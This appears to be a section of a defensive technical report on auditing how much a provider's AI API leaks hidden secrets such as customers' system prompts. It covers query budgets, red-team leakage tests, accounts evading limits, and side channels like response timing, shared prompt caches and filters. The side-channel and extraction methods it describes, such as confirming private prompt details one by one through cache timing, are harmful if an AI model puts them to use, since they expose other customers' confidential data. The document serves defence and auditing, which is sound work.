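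A single attempt reveals little about an attacker's success rate, so the testers need many secrets. Suppose the policy is meant to ensure that an attacker who uses the whole budget guesses a yes/no secret correctly at most 60% of the time. The testers attack 100 secrets, each drawn separately, and the policy fails if they get 69 or more right. If the true rate is 60%, the policy would still fail by chance about 4% of the time. A policy that really allowed 75% would fail 93% of the time, but one that allowed 65% would pass about three times in four.

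The testers should know the exact limits, since a real attacker can discover them by using up a few accounts. They should also have several accounts, to test whether the provider can link them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, which is a reasonable minimum here too. NIST warns that evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" would find, so passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it.

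The provider can check the testers by adding a leak on purpose. For example, it could add the weak hint described earlier, which is right 55% of the time and takes about 540 replies to read with 99% accuracy. If the testers had thousands of replies and still missed it, their failure to find other leaks is little evidence that none exist.

Testers should also keep their own count of queries and compare it with the provider's. They should include requests that they cut off halfway and requests that return several replies, because a counter can easily miss these.

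Outside testers need protection from the provider. Under the EU code, signatories may not retaliate against independent evaluators who follow its rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Signatories also need the evaluators' permission to train on the test queries. A provider could offer the same terms for a leakage test.

### Comparing the result with the predicted floor

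If the testers succeed with fewer queries than the theoretical minimum, the leakage estimate is too low. Fano's inequality gives the number of bits needed to reach the testers' accuracy. Dividing that number by the queries they sent about each secret gives a minimum for the leakage of the most revealing query, and the estimate is too low by at least the difference between the two.

Suppose the provider estimates leakage at 0.01 bits per query and the secret is a yes/no rule at even odds. Guessing it correctly 85% of the time requires 0.39 bits, so an attacker would need at least 39 queries. If the testers get 85 out of 100 secrets right with 20 queries each, the leakage must be about 0.02 bits per query. Even if they were lucky, the lower end of a 95% confidence range for their accuracy, 78%, implies 0.012 bits, which is still above the estimate. The provider should halve its query budget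 and look for the query type it missed.

The comparison has to use this floor rather than Kaneko and Baldwin's main formula, which gives 274 queries for the same case but isn't a true minimum.

Testers can need far more queries than the floor even if the estimate is not too high. If they need 400 queries, they may have missed the most revealing question. Kaneko and Baldwin call their bounds "purely theoretical lower limits". A provider shouldn't raise its budget just because one team of testers needed many queries.

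### Measuring again after a change

The provider should measure leakage again whenever it changes the model, the sampling settings, the output filter or anything else that affects what a reply shows. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* has a useful rule for its own safety reports, which requires a signatory to finish the new assessment before releasing any deliberate model change that undermines the safety case. Examples include further training and access to more tools.

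A full measurement after every small change would be slow, so the provider can first retest the query types that leaked most last time. If one of these leaked 0.01 bits through weak hints, about 3,400 new replies would be enough to detect a doubling nine times out of ten, as long as the provider calculates the leakage from the model's own probabilities. If leakage has clearly risen for any of them, the provider should run the full measurement.

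Features need testing in combination, because token bias and logprobs together reveal far more than either does alone. Five features that customers can switch on or off give 32 combinations, and forbidding the ones nobody needs takes less work than testing them.

Leakage can also rise when the provider has changed nothing, because attackers find better questions. NIST recommends continuous evaluation after release for this reason. A provider could repeat the test every six months, and sooner if someone publishes a new attack. Six months is also how often the EU code generally requires an updated report for a company's most capable models.

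### Finding out whom the limits catch

To measure false alarms, the provider should take a random sample of restricted accounts and ask reviewers to judge each one from its traffic, without telling them which restriction the account received. If 180 out of 200 belong to honest customers, the true share among all restricted accounts is probably between 85% and 94%.

A provider should sample each kind of restriction separately. If it restricts 4,200 accounts and suspends 60 of them, a random sample of 200 would include about three suspensions. The provider should review all 60 suspensions, since wrongful ones do the most harm.

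Successful appeals are a poor substitute for this sample. If the provider restricted 1,000 honest customers and 50 of them appealed, 45 successfully, the appeals record would show only 45 of the 1,000 mistakes.

Checking a random sample of accounts is unlikely to reveal attackers that the provider's detectors missed. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, a random sample of 1,000 has at most a 10% chance of including one. The provider can instead run test attacks among its ordinary traffic and count how many the detectors flag. Twenty test attacks give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the detectors flag 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval is 36% to 81%.

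The provider should also look at what honest customers were doing when they reached the limit. If most had sent only ordinary questions, the leakage estimate for those questions is probably too high, or the budget adds together queries about unrelated secrets.

### Accounts that stop just under the limit

An unusual number of accounts just below a limit suggests that people have found the limit and are working around it. Suppose the budget is 1,000 queries. In one month, 60 accounts finish with between 801 and 850 queries, 55 with between 851 and 900, and 50 with between 901 and 950. If that trend continues, about 45 should finish with between 951 and 1,000. If 400 do, that is about 355 more than the trend explains.

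Accounts that stop just below their budget may have an innocent reason. Customers who receive a warning at 90% of the budget often slow down, and careful developers program their software to stop before it gets an error. The pattern is more suspicious if the provider has never disclosed the limit, or if the accounts are new, ask about the same secret and share a payment method.

Some users may be evading the limits even if the distribution is smooth. The accounts in the alleged Alibaba campaign averaged 26 queries a day, far below any limit they would have needed to avoid.

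### Leaks outside the text

A leakage estimate based on text misses anything else that an attacker can measure, such as how long the reply takes. Suppose a safety check runs only when the discount rule exists, and adds Δ milliseconds to the reply. If response times otherwise vary in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and Δ is small compared with σ, each reply leaks about

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{8\sigma^2\ln 2}\text{ bits}$$

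about a yes/no secret at even odds. A delay of 50 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 250, leaks 0.0072 bits, the same as the hint that is right 55% of the time. An attacker with a steadier connection, and a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, gets about six times as much.

The same formula works for the number of hidden reasoning tokens, which some APIs report on the bill. If the rule adds 20 tokens to a count that normally varies by 100, the bill leaks another 0.0072 bits. Rounding the count reduces the leak, but an attacker can look for queries whose counts fall close to a rounding boundary.

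Someone watching an encrypted connection can see the size of each message and could use the length of the visible reply to learn about the customer's conversation. A query budget doesn't prevent this because the observer sends no queries. The provider can instead pad messages to a standard size or send the reply in larger pieces. The length reveals nothing extra to someone who can already read the reply.

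Caching can leak much more if customers share a cache. A provider may store its processing of the start of a prompt and reuse it when another request begins the same way, which makes that reply faster. A fast reply can therefore reveal that someone else recently sent the same text. Suppose a private prompt contains ten details, each with 1,024 possible values. Guessing all ten at once could take 2^100 attempts, but an attacker who can confirm them one at a time needs at most 10,240. Keeping a separate cache for each customer prevents this leak.

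Filters can leak information as well. If a filter blocks every reply that contains the secret, an attacker can use a blocked reply to confirm a guess. OWASP also lists attacks that exploit a model's input filters to obtain information about its weights and design.

One test can cover all these channels. The provider runs the service with and without the planted secret and records everything except the text: times, sizes, token counts, errors and prices. It then trains a classifier to tell the two versions apart and tests it on new replies. The 50-millisecond delay in the first example would let a classifier be right about 54% of the time, and the provider would need about 1,300 replies to distinguish that reliably from guessing. If the classifier does no better than chance, any remaining leak is probably small, at least for the queries tested.

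### What to publish

A provider can publish enough for customers to judge its policy without telling attackers which queries to use. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that their bounds don't in themselves increase the practical risk, which is a fair claim about a general formula. But a list of leakage figures for each type of query would show attackers which types to try first.

The first two columns of this table are a one-page record for an imaginary provider. The third lists what the provider should share only with a regulator or an auditor.

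| Item | Public record | Regulator or auditor only |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Customers' system prompts, but not memorised text | The secrets tested and the entropy of each |
| Signal | Text only, with no logprobs and no visible reasoning | Side channels that remain open |
| Promise | An attacker who uses the whole budget guesses a yes/no secret at most 60% of the time | Leakage for each query type, with intervals and methods |
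| Limits | A total budget for each secret, which resets only when the secret changes | The size of the budget, the alert points and the rules for linking accounts |
| Attack test | An outside firm guessed 58 of 100 planted secrets in September 2026 | The attacks that worked and how many queries each took |
| Honest customers | 4,200 accounts restricted and 60 suspended, with two suspensions reversed on appeal | The detector's features and thresholds, and the cases reviewed |
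| Validity | Expires at the next change of model or API, or after six months | The full history of changes |

The public record should include failed tests. If the outside firm had guessed 72 secrets, the provider should have fixed the problem before publishing both the old result and the new one. If a provider could leave out failures, it could repeat the test until it passed by luck.

The EU code already has a similar division. Signatories give the AI Office their full safety report, including the system prompt, and redact only what national security law requires. Where a public summary is necessary, they can remove details that would weaken their defences or expose sensitive commercial information.

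The auditor also needs to know that the provider hasn't changed the confidential figures since publication. The provider can add a long random string to the confidential record, hash the whole file, and print the hash on the public page. If anyone later changes a figure, the hash will no longer match.
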